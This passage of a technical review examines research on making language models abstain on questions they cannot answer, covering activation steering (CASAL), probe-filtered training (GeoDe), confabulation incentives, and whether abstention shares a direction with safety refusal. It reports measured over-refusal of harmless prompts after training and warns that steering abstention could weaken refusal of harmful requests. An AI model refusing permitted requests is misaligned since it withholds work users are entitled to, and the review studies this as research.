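2. Record the activation h at one layer, at the last token of each question, and compute v, the average for unknown questions minus the average for known ones. The target is h + αv for an unknown question and h − αv for a known one.
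3. Train part of that layer to turn each activation into its target, by minimising the squared distance between them. Put the trained weights back into the model and leave everything else unchanged.

In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the averages were (1.5, 1.5) for answerable questions and (4.5, 2.5) for unanswerable ones, so v is (3, 1). If those groups stood for known and unknown questions and α were 1, the average targets would be (−1.5, 0.5) and (7.5, 3.5). The gap between the groups would grow from (3, 1) to (9, 3). In general, the gap between the average targets is 1 + 2α times the original gap.

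After training, the layer receives no labels marking which questions are unknown. The direction in which it pushes depends on the activation it receives, so it can treat known and unknown questions differently only if earlier layers have already computed something that separates them. CASAL thus builds a kind of probe into the layer together with the steering. Adding a constant vector does not, which is the most plausible reason why CASAL could raise abstention without raising over-abstention as much.

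Yang and colleagues compared CASAL with a common steering method that adds a constant vector while the model runs. The two methods gave similar results on unknown questions, but Yang and colleagues report that the constant vector lowered accuracy on questions the model had previously answered correctly, while CASAL preserved it.

They also compared it with three standard kinds of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on the desired replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of a better and a worse reply. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several replies and rewards those that beat the group's average. The table gives results for two test sets drawn from a different part of the training dataset:

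| Test set and method | Unknown questions attempted | Known questions declined | Accuracy on known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, before training | 50.7% | 7.9% | 95.8% |
| TriviaQA, SFT | 35.4% | 15.1% | 90.3% |
| TriviaQA, DPO | 33.8% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| TriviaQA, GRPO | 33.1% | 18.1% | 87.3% |
| TriviaQA, CASAL | 32.4% | 11.7% | 90.1% |
| PopQA, before training | 74.4% | 18.2% | 91.1% |
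| PopQA, SFT | 24.0% | 20.9% | 85.7% |
| PopQA, DPO | 24.9% | 19.2% | 84.0% |
| PopQA, GRPO | 24.2% | 21.1% | 81.0% |
| PopQA, CASAL | 23.4% | 19.1% | 84.3% |

Yang and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of unknown questions that the model attempts to answer. When this rate falls, the model is abstaining on a larger share of unknown questions, but the rate doesn't measure how often it abstains on known ones.

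The paper reports a reduction of about 30% to 40% but doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative change. Neither reading fits both results. The rate fell by 18 points on TriviaQA, or 36% of its starting value, and by 51 points on PopQA, or 69%.

CASAL attempted about as many unknown questions as the other trained models, with differences of at most three points. Its advantage on TriviaQA was that it declined fewer known questions than the other three. On PopQA it had no clear advantage in any column, and SFT was slightly more accurate.

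### What happens to the known questions

With CASAL, accuracy fell by about six points on TriviaQA and seven on PopQA. The table therefore doesn't support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that CASAL reduces hallucination without degrading performance on known questions.

The loss may be larger than the accuracy column suggests. Before training, the PopQA model declined 18.2% of known questions and had an accuracy of 91.1%. These add up to more than 100%, so accuracy presumably covers only the questions that the model tried to answer. On that assumption, multiplying the share attempted by the accuracy gives the share of all known questions that the model answered correctly:

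| Test set | Before training | After CASAL |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.921 × 0.958 = 88% | 0.883 × 0.901 = 80% |
| PopQA | 0.818 × 0.911 = 75% | 0.809 × 0.843 = 68% |

With CASAL, the model therefore gave about nine fewer correct answers per hundred known questions on TriviaQA and six fewer on PopQA. It also attempted 18 fewer of every hundred unknown questions on TriviaQA and 51 fewer on PopQA, which may well be worth the lost correct answers.

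Results were better in a separate comparison, where accuracy on known TriviaQA questions went from 95.8% before CASAL to 95.3% after, with slightly fewer refusals. Scores on general tests also hardly changed. For example, the score on the GSM8K math problems went from 77.5 to 77.0.

CASAL also worked on a model that answers questions about images. On questions about dishes from around the world, the share of unknown questions the model attempted fell from 72.4% to 33.3%. Its accuracy on the known questions it attempted rose from 76.7% to 90.4%, but the share of known questions it declined also rose, from 13.9% to 25.4%. As a result, the share of all known questions it answered correctly rose only from 66% to 67%. Most of the gain in accuracy probably came from declining questions it would have got wrong.

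Inconsistent figures weaken the evidence for transfer to an entirely different dataset. Yang and colleagues report that after training on TriviaQA, the share of unknown questions attempted on EntityQA fell from 50.7% to 11.7%. But the starting rate and accuracy match those for the TriviaQA test set to the second decimal, and the starting accuracy, 95.8%, conflicts with the 88.6% they give for EntityQA elsewhere. Someone may have copied the wrong row. In the same comparison, they report that the rate on TriviaQA after CASAL is 18.2%, but in the September 2025 version they gave 28.8%, with the same refusal rate and accuracy. The drop on EntityQA may be real, but its size is uncertain.

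### The cost of training

CASAL stands out more for its training efficiency than for its effect on abstention. Yang and colleagues report that CASAL trained on 640 examples matched or beat the other methods trained on 12,800. They also report that it uses less than a thirtieth as much training compute per token as LoRA fine-tuning.

CASAL saves compute mostly by measuring its error at the layer it trains. Ordinary fine-tuning of only layer 16 in a 32-layer model runs all 32 layers at each step to get the output, then passes the error back through 16 layers. After the researcher has stored the activations that enter layer 16, CASAL needs to run only that layer. It also uses a single token per question, whereas the other methods process every token of the reply.

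The comparison excludes the compute needed to sample ten answers per question for CASAL's labels. This is fair to the other methods, because they used the same labels, but for someone starting from scratch, the sampling could take more compute than the training.

Yang and colleagues also argue that training avoids having to steer every time the model runs. This saves little, because adding a vector of a few thousand numbers takes almost no time compared with running a model with billions of weights. The better reason to train is that the resulting push depends on the question.

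The experiments cover short factual questions, and Yang and colleagues have not systematically tested CASAL on reasoning models. This matters for current systems because a model that reasons at length has more opportunity to override a change made at the end of the question.

### Using a probe to choose training examples

An abstention direction can also guide training without being used to steer activations. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem with ordinary abstention training, which teaches a model to write "I don't know" to questions it previously answered wrongly. The training labels contain errors because some correct answers are lucky guesses and some wrong ones are slips.

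Their method, GeoDe, first trains a logistic regression on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict whether the model answers correctly. The boundary between the two predictions is a hyperplane, a flat surface that cuts the activation space in two. For each remaining question, they compute the signed distance of its activation h from this surface:

d = (w·h + b) / ‖w‖

A positive d means the probe predicts a correct answer, and a large distance on either side means a confident prediction. GeoDe keeps only the 25% of questions farthest from the surface. It pairs those on the positive side with their correct answers and those on the negative side with "I don't know", then fine-tunes the model on these pairs in the usual way.

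Questions near the surface are poor training material. For the tenth of questions nearest it, the probe's AUC was below 0.6, close to chance. An and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on equally large sets of questions from three distances and scored each model on "reliability", the harmonic mean of its F1 scores for answering known questions and for abstaining on unknown ones. On TriviaQA, reliability was 77.6 after training on the farthest questions, 74.6 after training on the middle ones and 73.2 after training on the nearest.

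The gain over simpler methods was modest. R-Tuning, which labels questions by whether the model got them right and keeps them all, scored 75.0. A stricter version that keeps only questions the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times scored 76.2. A probe may therefore offer little beyond saving the compute needed to sample ten answers. Filtering more heavily, to only the farthest 6% of questions, lowered the score to 68.1, probably because too few examples remained.

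In another experiment, with 20,000 training questions, a larger share of questions labelled as known led to more right answers and more wrong ones. Choosing questions by distance can change this share, so some of GeoDe's effect may come from the balance of labels rather than their quality. An and colleagues conclude that abstention training can't eliminate hallucination and over-abstention at the same time.

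GeoDe provides little evidence about what the direction does inside the model, since the probe is used only to pick and label the training data. A direction could be useful for picking and labeling data even if it had no effect on the model's replies.

### Counting right answers lost and wrong answers avoided

Whether an intervention is worth using depends on how many right answers it loses, how many wrong ones it prevents, and how bad a wrong answer is. Abstention and over-abstention rates are not enough to decide this.

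The following numbers are invented. A model gets 1,000 questions, and steering changes its replies like this:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 620 | 280 | 100 |
| After steering | 500 | 120 | 380 |

Steering removes 160 wrong answers but also 120 right ones. Give each right answer one point, each abstention zero and each wrong answer a penalty of c points:

score = right answers − c × wrong answers

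The same intervention, with the same abstention rates, can lower or raise the score depending on the penalty for wrong answers. A quiz app might deduct half a point for each one. The score is then 620 − 140 = 480 before steering and 500 − 60 = 440 after, so steering lowers it by 40 points. For questions about drug doses, the penalty might be three points. The score then rises from 620 − 840 = −220 to 500 − 360 = 140, a gain of 360 points.

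Steering leaves the score unchanged when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the right answers lost divided by the wrong answers removed, here 120 / 160 = 0.75. If a model has a probability p of being right and the penalty is c, answering a question earns p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above c / (1 + c). That threshold is 33% for a penalty of half a point and 75% for a penalty of three. If steering only turned answers into abstentions, the model would have been right on 120 of the 280 questions it newly declined, or 43%, which is the threshold for a penalty of 0.75. On average, these questions were therefore worth answering in the quiz app but not in the medical case.

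Itai and colleagues' results don't allow this calculation, because their judge did not grade the answers. An and colleagues did report right and wrong answers in one test, where the model received passages that contained the correct answer:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention training | 71.2% | 28.8% | 0% | – |
| Prompt to abstain when unsure | 58.1% | 17.9% | 24.0% | 1.2 |
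| R-Tuning | 61.0% | 11.8% | 27.2% | 0.6 |
| Probe labels, no filtering | 67.3% | 13.0% | 19.7% | 0.25 |
| GeoDe | 51.5% | 9.2% | 39.3% | 1.0 |

The last two columns can be calculated from the others, and the last two methods both use the activation at the end of the question. GeoDe had the lowest share of wrong answers in this comparison, but it lost about one right answer for every wrong one it removed. The version without filtering lost one right answer for every four wrong ones. Compared with that version, GeoDe gave 3.8 points fewer wrong answers and 15.8 points fewer right ones, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good.

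The reliability score obscures this difference. Most users with a moderate penalty for errors would prefer the version without filtering, but it scores 61.0 and GeoDe scores 61.8. A variant of GeoDe that reads the activation after the model has written an answer gave the same share of wrong answers as the version in the table (9.2%) and more right ones (55.8%), so it was better whatever the penalty.

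## When the signal is present and the model answers anyway

A model may need steering or extra training to decline an unanswerable question even when a probe can detect from its activations that the question has no answer. One possible reason is that training rewarded guessing over "I don't know". The model may also represent whether a question is answerable separately from how it chooses a reply, or the probe may pick up information that the model never uses. It helps to check how large the gap between activations and replies is before choosing between these explanations, because several published gaps are harder to interpret than they look.

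### How often models answer when they should decline

*AbstentionBench* measures models' behaviour without using probes. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention because, for example, nobody knows the answer, the premise is false or a detail is missing. One illustration asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but does not state the dog's weight.

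Researchers at Meta tested 20 models on questions that call for abstention. The share that a model declined ranged from almost none on one medical dataset to almost all on a set of known unknowns. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had similar averages, so size made little difference. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact rates are out of date.

Training models to reason made them abstain less. The Meta researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from and reported that abstention fell by an average of 24%. For the two Llama-based models from the first section, it fell by 20 points, or 30%. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, which reasoning training targets. When the researchers let one of the models, s1.1, reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but its abstention rate stayed flat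 on one set of math problems and fell on another.

The models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning before giving a definite answer. These doubts are an imperfect sign that a model has noticed a problem with the question, because counting them as abstention also produced more false alarms on answerable questions. This was especially true for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work.

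Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time on replies from two ordinary models. If it makes more mistakes on replies from reasoning models, that could explain part of the drop, though probably not most of it.

*PhantomBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, tests models on concepts that don't exist. It reports that models respond to these much as they do to rare real concepts. This supports using invented names to stand in for gaps in a model's knowledge, although similar replies don't guarantee similar activations.

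### Answerability and abstention in Llama 3.1 8B

A 2026 forum post reports that a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's activation at the last prompt token separated SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy. Yet the model correctly abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions. The post concludes that the model represents answerability clearly but often doesn't act on it.

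The post's own counts make this conclusion less secure:

| Questions | Answered | Declined | Share declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1,696 | 641 | 27.4% |
| Unanswerable | 780 | 252 | 24.4% |

The model declined answerable questions slightly more often than unanswerable ones. One possible reason is that a model with 8 billion parameters doesn't know the answers to all of SelfAware's trivia questions. If it declined because it didn't know the answer, those 641 replies were not mistakes. Its abstentions would then depend on what it knows, while the probe's labels depend on whether anyone could know the answer, so there would be little reason to expect them to match.

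The other possible reason is that the judge, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, is a small model and may have mislabelled replies. It labelled all 15 replies correctly in the post's manual check, but a judge that is wrong 18% of the time would still pass such a check about one time in twenty. Many of the unanswerable questions are philosophical or subjective, and a reply that describes several views without choosing one could count as either an answer or an abstention. In *AbstentionBench*, models did fairly well only on questions without a known answer, which is another reason to doubt that the true rate here is as low as 24.4%.

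The post reports that a second probe, trained to detect correct abstention, reached a balanced accuracy of only 74.1%, and interprets this as a sign that the model represents its choice to abstain only weakly. However, all 252 correct abstentions are on unanswerable questions. A rule that flags every unanswerable question would catch all of them and correctly leave 2,337 of the other 3,117 questions (75%) unflagged, for a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. Reusing the answerability probe should therefore have scored about 86%. The second probe's lower score probably reflects poor fitting, with only 252 positive examples, and is weak evidence about how the model represents abstention.

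Lower scores along the answerability direction mean less answerable. The unanswerable questions that the model answered averaged −1.82, and the ones it declined averaged −1.47. Among answerable questions, the declined ones also scored slightly higher. If this direction drove abstention, the declined questions should score lower, as Slobodkin and colleagues had found with reading-comprehension questions. The direction from SelfAware may partly reflect the genre of the question, which would explain why it predicts abstention so poorly.

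### Separate probes for solvability and for the verdict

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) trained a "knowledge probe" for whether a problem is solvable and a "verbalization probe" for whether the model's reply treats it as solvable. The knowledge probe's labels mark whether the problem is solvable, not whether the model knows this, so "solvability probe" and "verdict probe" are more neutral names.

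The questions came from ReliableMath, which has 313 solvable math problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants with a missing condition or an added contradiction. One variant asks how many license plates have two different letters followed by two different digits, then requires the two letters to be the same. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170. On this trace, the solvability probe scored +0.72, a 67% probability that the problem is unsolvable. The verdict probe scored −2.59, a 7% probability that the model would call it unsolvable.

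Xiros and colleagues sampled 20 tokens from each response and trained logistic regressions on the activations. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled the verdicts and agreed closely with two human annotators. The plainest prompt only asked for the problem to be solved, another allowed "unsolvable" as an answer, and a "biased" one also said the problem was very likely unsolvable.

The last two columns of the table below add up their published figures to show how often each probe's prediction changed when the biased prompt replaced the plain one, on unsolvable problems:

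| Model | Solvability AUC | Verdict AUC | Cosine between directions | Solvability changed | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.655 | 0.844 | 0.255 | 30.3% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.728 | 0.902 | 0.349 | 18.3% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 0.790 | 0.831 | 0.473 | 19.6% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 0.872 | 0.937 | 0.504 | 28.2% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.647 | 21.8% | 39.3% |
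| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 0.851 | 0.929 | 0.609 | 25.7% | 55.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.814 | 0.884 | 0.380 | 15.1% | 61.9% |

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and the values here correspond to angles between about 50 and 75 degrees. Xiros and colleagues take the low values as evidence that the model represents solvability and its verdict separately. But Kazei's two methods gave directions about as far apart for a single behaviour in one model. Two noisy probes can point in different directions even when they detect the same thing. Training the solvability probe twice, on separate halves of the problems, would show how much of the angle is due to noise.

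With stronger hints, every model labeled more unsolvable problems correctly and still rarely mislabeled solvable ones. The verdict probe's predictions changed much more often than the solvability probe's. Xiros and colleagues conclude that prompts mostly change the model's stated verdict on solvability, not its internal understanding.

This result partly follows from the probes' training. The training data pooled the responses to all the prompts, and a problem has the same solvability label whatever the prompt, so the solvability probe learns to ignore anything that changes with the prompt. The verdict often changes with the prompt, so the verdict probe has to track that change. The solvability probe's prediction still changed in 15% to 30% of cases.

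The same objection applies to their comparison of replies to unsolvable problems. Abstentions and fabricated solutions differed more in the verdict probe's score than in the solvability probe's. But both kinds of reply have the same solvability label and opposite verdict labels, so the verdict probe should separate them better in almost any model.

The solvability AUCs may also be slightly too high. The strongest prompt, which cites a contradiction or missing information, appeared only with unsolvable problems, so a probe could score higher by recognising the prompt. That prompt was probably in the training data, because unsolvable problems made up 81% of the solvability probe's examples and would have made up only 78% if every prompt had appeared with every problem.

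In the three reasoning models, the solvability probe's accuracy was above chance from the start of the reasoning and stayed fairly level. The verdict probe started lower, improved as the reasoning went on and was most accurate in the final response. This is consistent with the models picking up signs of unsolvability early and settling on a reply later. The evidence of unused knowledge would be stronger if the solvability probe also did well when tested only on responses in which the model tried to solve the problem.

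### Steering only where the probe reads "unsolvable"

Xiros and colleagues then steered Qwen3-4B Instruct along each direction and along a combination of the two. At high strengths, adding the verdict direction or the combination at every token raised false abstention on solvable problems from 0.01 to roughly 0.6–0.8. Adding a constant vector had a similar effect on factual questions.

They then added a gate:

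h′ = h + m·s·w if p > 0.5, and h′ = h otherwise

Here w is the unit-length steering direction, s is the average length of an activation at that layer, m sets the strength, and p is the solvability probe's output at that token. The paper's examples show that a high p means the probe classifies the problem as unsolvable. On the license plate problem, the reported p was 67%, so the gate would open and steering would push the model towards declining. The paper also describes the gate as opening where the model shows "latent solving capacity", which suggests that it opens on solvable problems. But the method needs to steer the unsolvable problems, and a gate that worked this way would leave them alone and steer the solvable ones.

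With the gate, false abstention on solvable problems fell back to a low rate, and the model still declined more of the unsolvable ones. Steering along the combined direction worked best in Qwen3-4B, but the solvability direction alone worked better in Qwen3-30B.

The method is selective mostly because the gate decides which tokens to steer. This makes the method close to a classifier that switches on an "unsolvable" reply. The obvious baseline is a rule that uses no steering and declines whenever the solvability probe's average output over the response is high enough. If that rule did as well, the steering would add little.

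In Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B, the same steering moved the activations but had no detectable effect on abstention, with or without the gate. Xiros and colleagues conclude that these directions play no causal role in abstention in either model. Zhang and colleagues had greatly increased abstention on ambiguous questions in Llama 3.1 8B by using a different direction. Steering can therefore affect abstention in this model, but a direction that predicts the model's verdict with an AUC of 0.844 doesn't necessarily control it.

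### Reasoning models that run out of room

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, researchers at Nanjing University gave five reasoning models math problems that were missing a condition or otherwise flawed. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem didn't give enough information, so their failures to abstain can't be due to a lack of permission.

The five models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems, and made up solutions in 17% to 28% of responses. A large share of responses reached the 10,000-token limit without a conclusion, often while going back and forth about the missing information. For the distilled Llama 8B model, 55.3% of responses ended this way and only 27.8% gave a made-up solution. Counting every failure to abstain as a confabulation would therefore overstate how often these models confabulated.

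To see what the models had recognised, the researchers interrupted the reasoning and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases that ran out of tokens, the model could then correctly reply "I don't know". They also asked the models to explain why the question was unanswerable, and many of the explanations were right. But asking this reveals that the question is unanswerable, so a correct explanation shows that the model can find the flaw when told there is one, not that it had already found it.

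Linear probes were trained on activations from throughout the reasoning, and their predictions were averaged up to each point. Accuracy rose as the reasoning continued and was above 80% by the end for most models. Some of this increase may come from the reasoning text. Once the model has written that the problem lacks information, a probe can use the activations for those words without detecting an unstated judgement.

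The researchers used the probe to trigger an intervention. When its output passed a threshold, they inserted an instruction saying that the question might lack information and telling the model not to guess, and they also let the model stop early. On the test set SUM, with 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems, the results were:

| Model | Probe AUC | Abstention, before → after | Accuracy on answerable problems, before → after |
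|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.879 | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 0.912 | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 0.908 | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.925 | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.936 | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

Abstention rose by 24 to 53 points, and accuracy never fell by more than 2.5 points. This is a better tradeoff between abstention and accuracy than most of the steering results show, perhaps because the model can still check the problem after it reads the instruction.

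The probe was a better trigger than the model's own interim answers on this test set. R1 Distill Qwen 7B abstained on 73.9% of the problems when the probe triggered the intervention, compared with 41.6% when the trigger was the interrupted model replying "I don't know". The researchers did not test inserting the instruction into every response, so the experiment doesn't show how much the probe contributes beyond the instruction. It also doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads, because the intervention adds text and doesn't change the activations directly.

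### Changing a belief without changing the solution

Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence is Not Competence*, did change the activations. Their probe predicted whether Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral Small 24B would solve a problem, which they call the model's solvability belief. All of their problems had solutions, unlike the flawed ones in ReliableMath. They chose 423 problems that a model had solved and 423 that it had not, matched by topic and length. The probe was right 70% to 75% of the time, and more complex classifiers did no better.

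They then took problems that the probe predicted the model would fail and added the probe's direction at the last prompt token. On difficult math problems, the probe's average output rose from 0.04 to 0.97, but the model solved 8.4% of them both before and after. Results on logic puzzles, programming and planning were similar, with accuracy changing by at most 0.2 points. Steering in the opposite direction on problems the model could solve didn't change accuracy either.

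The jump in the probe's output from 0.04 to 0.97 isn't evidence that the model's belief changed. A logistic probe applies a sigmoid to w·h + b, and adding αw to the activation h raises this sum by α‖w‖², whatever w means to the model. The jump requires an increase of about 6.7, which a large enough α will always produce if the probe reads the steered layer. Checking later layers, or asking the model how likely it was to succeed, would have been a better test.

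Accuracy is also the wrong outcome to measure in a study of abstention. Making a model more confident about a hard problem doesn't make it able to solve the problem, so we would expect accuracy to stay the same even if confidence controlled whether the model tried. The reverse experiment, lowering the model's confidence, is more relevant because a model that expected to fail might give up and lose accuracy. Accuracy didn't fall, but Sanyal and colleagues didn't measure abstention.

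They explain the null result by geometry. For a set of activations whose variance along its principal directions is λ₁, λ₂ and so on, they compute the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The participation ratio is 10 if the variance is spread equally over ten directions. It is 100 / 82, or about 1.2, if there are only two directions and one has nine times the variance of the other. The ratio was 34 to 44 for activations at the end of the prompt and 16 to 18 for activations during the reasoning. Sanyal and colleagues argue that a push along one direction in the larger space can't change what happens in the smaller one.

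That can't be true in general. Lavi and colleagues also added a single vector just before the reply, and it changed their models' abstention rate by more than 70 points. A drop in the number of dimensions doesn't show which information is lost, and a choice between two replies needs only one dimension.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) gives better evidence that a strong signal can predict behaviour poorly. Its probe detected errors in a model's context almost perfectly, including types it was not trained on, but did not predict whether the model's final answer would be wrong. The researchers had expected failure to be more likely when the signal persisted from step to step, but report that it was not. A model can recover from a corrupted context or fail for some other reason, so detecting the error and predicting the outcome are different tasks.

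### Training that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models confabulate because training and evaluation reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while abstaining is worth zero. The best strategy is always to answer, so a model could represent its uncertainty perfectly and still gain nothing by abstaining.

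They also derive a lower bound on errors after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the model's probabilities fail to separate valid statements from random errors in an equal mix. V and E are the sets of valid statements and errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays the model cannot learn, the misclassification rate is near one half. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V| / |E| is tiny. A well-calibrated model would therefore nearly always state a wrong date.

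This bound covers cases where the model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so it explains confabulation when the signal is missing. Only the argument about scoring explains why a model would answer even when the signal is present. That argument applies more directly to unknown questions than to unanswerable ones. If a question has no right answer, a guess scores zero, the same as abstaining. The argument therefore covers unanswerable questions only if training creates a general habit of answering that carries over to them.

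*AbstentionBench* offers some evidence of this habit. The Meta researchers tested Tülu 3, a series of models released at successive stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly raised the abstention rate, but the last stage, reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers, lowered it. The reward isn't the only cause, since fine-tuning had already reduced abstention on questions with missing context, possibly because the training data contained few of them. The most direct test of Kalai and colleagues' explanation would be to train a model under different scoring rules, which they did not do.

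### Whether the model uses the signal

Training that rewards guessing would explain why a model answers despite a signal that it doesn't know, but not what happens inside the model. The model may represent its judgement of whether it knows separately from its reply, in which case training could change the reply and leave the judgement intact. Or the probe may read information that the model never uses. These two possibilities are hard to tell apart.

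The best evidence that models can use the information comes from prompting. In experiments by Xiros and colleagues, hints greatly increased abstention on unsolvable problems but only slightly on solvable ones. If the hints had simply made the model more likely to decline, they would have raised both, as steering without a gate did. The model must therefore have had some way to tell the problems apart. This conclusion doesn't depend on any probe, but it also doesn't show that the model used the particular direction a probe found.

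*Nudgeability* (2026) describes a less selective effect. The experiments inserted a sentence of confidence or doubt into a model's reasoning, then recorded whether the model answered by itself or delegated the problem to a tool. Models delegated more after doubt than after confidence in all 18 combinations of open model and task, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. But only 42% of the changes suited the model's actual ability on the problem, 2 points more than if the changes had fallen on random problems. Without an inserted sentence, the models' choices did reflect their ability to some extent. Inserted doubt can therefore change whether a model delegates without making it much better at judging when it should. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues for a closer link between confidence and action, using questions with four answer options.

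To show that a model uses a particular direction, researchers must remove it while the model is free to abstain. Slobodkin and colleagues' erasure experiment on Flan-UL2 came closest, but the model kept some of its ability to decline unanswerable questions. The remaining ability could have come from other tokens, from information that a linear probe can't read, or from a process that doesn't depend on what they erased.

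## Whether "I don't know" and safety refusal share a direction

Intervening on an abstention direction may also change replies unrelated to missing knowledge. Itai and colleagues warn that steering a model to say "I don't know" less often could make it less careful about harmful requests. Conversely, safety training could make a model decline harmless trivia questions.

Ordinary training already causes side effects of this kind. Son and colleagues fine-tuned three models either to decline questions they couldn't answer or to refuse unsafe requests, then tested both behaviours. The harmless prompts below come from XSTest, a benchmark that includes safe requests that sound alarming, such as one about annihilating bed bugs.

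| Model | Trivia questions declined, before → after safety training | Harmless XSTest prompts declined, before → after knowledge training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 17.2% → 32.3% | 26.4% → 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% → 40.0% | 35.3% → 54.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.2% → 41.9% | 82.8% → 68.6% |

Safety training made all three models decline more trivia questions, and knowledge training made two of them decline more harmless requests. This doesn't show that the two behaviours share a direction, because fine-tuning changes a model in many ways. Gemma's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 71 to 57 after safety training, so it may have declined more trivia questions because it could answer fewer of them correctly.

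### Conflicting measurements

Studies from 2026 that compare the directions themselves disagree. In the ICML workshop paper *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found the two directions nearly perpendicular. Son and colleagues found them strongly aligned in six models.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares eleven categories of refusal. None is limited to questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer, so the table uses the two closest categories, "incomplete" and "indeterminate" requests, which are too vague to answer.

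| Study | Model | Prompts | Layers compared | Cosine with safety direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaliyan | Llama-3.1-8B | Contrasting pairs for each behaviour | Same layer, average over all layers | 0.049 (highest 0.183) |
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Minimal pairs for each cause | Layer 19 with layer 17 | 0.190 |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | Gemma-2-9B | Unmatched sets | Layer 20 | 0.13 to 0.72 |
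| Son and colleagues | Six models | Minimal pairs, also matched across the two behaviours | Layer with the highest cosine | 0.70 to 0.79 |

An average over all layers is lower than a peak, but this explains little of the gap, because even Aaliyan's highest value is 0.183. Itai and colleagues compared the directions at the layers where each had the most effect. Models represent information differently from layer to layer, so this choice may have lowered the cosine they measured.

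The choice of model doesn't explain the disagreement either, because three of the studies include Gemma-2-9B and their results for it still differ. Aaliyan found a cosine of 0.123 at the model's top safety layer, Son and colleagues found 0.711 at their peak layer, and the values in *There Is More to Refusal* cover almost that whole range. The prompts are therefore the most likely cause.

### How a shared part can give a low or a high cosine

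Suppose the "I don't know" and safety refusal directions have three coordinates: the first is shared, the second is specific to missing knowledge, and the third is specific to safety. If the directions are (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), their dot product is 1 and each has a squared length of 10, so their cosine is 1 / 10, or 0.10. If they are (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5), the dot product is still 1 but each squared length is 1.25, so the cosine is 1 / 1.25, or 0.80.

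The shared part is the same size in both cases. The specific parts can include differences in topic and wording, for example if the knowledge prompts are trivia questions and the safety prompts are instructions. Matching the prompts more carefully removes some of these differences and can raise the cosine from 0.10 towards 0.80 without any change in the model.

A low cosine therefore doesn't make steering safe. In the first case, the shared part makes up 1 / √10, or 32%, of each direction's length, so a push of 16 along the missing-knowledge direction would move the activation by about 5 along the shared coordinate. For the cosine of 0.190 in Qwen3-4B, the shared part would make up √0.19, or 44%, of each direction's length and the shift would be about 7, assuming the shared part has equal weight in both directions. If later layers use that coordinate to determine whether the model declines,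 both behaviours could change.

Poorly matched prompts can also raise the cosine. *There Is More to Refusal* computes most of its directions by subtracting the average activation of the same pool of harmless prompts. Suppose the averages for vague, harmful and harmless prompts were all equally far apart. They would form an equilateral triangle, so the directions from the harmless average to the other two would be 60 degrees apart, giving a cosine of 0.5. The paper describes cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical. Values in that range could arise just from subtracting the same average, so they are weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

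The measured overlap also depends on where the safety prompts come from. The direction for safety prompts from the CoCoNot dataset had an average cosine of 0.64 with the directions for the four non-safety categories, whose prompts all came from CoCoNot too. For safety prompts from another dataset, WildGuardMix, the average was only 0.24. Some of the apparent overlap may therefore come from the dataset's style.

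### Matching prompts across both behaviours

Son and colleagues controlled for this by writing 213 sets of four prompts that share a topic and a sentence pattern. One set asks how to find a phone number:

- For the knowledge refusal, the number belongs to Zane Carter, a character in an invented novel. The answerable control asks for the number of the Library of Congress.
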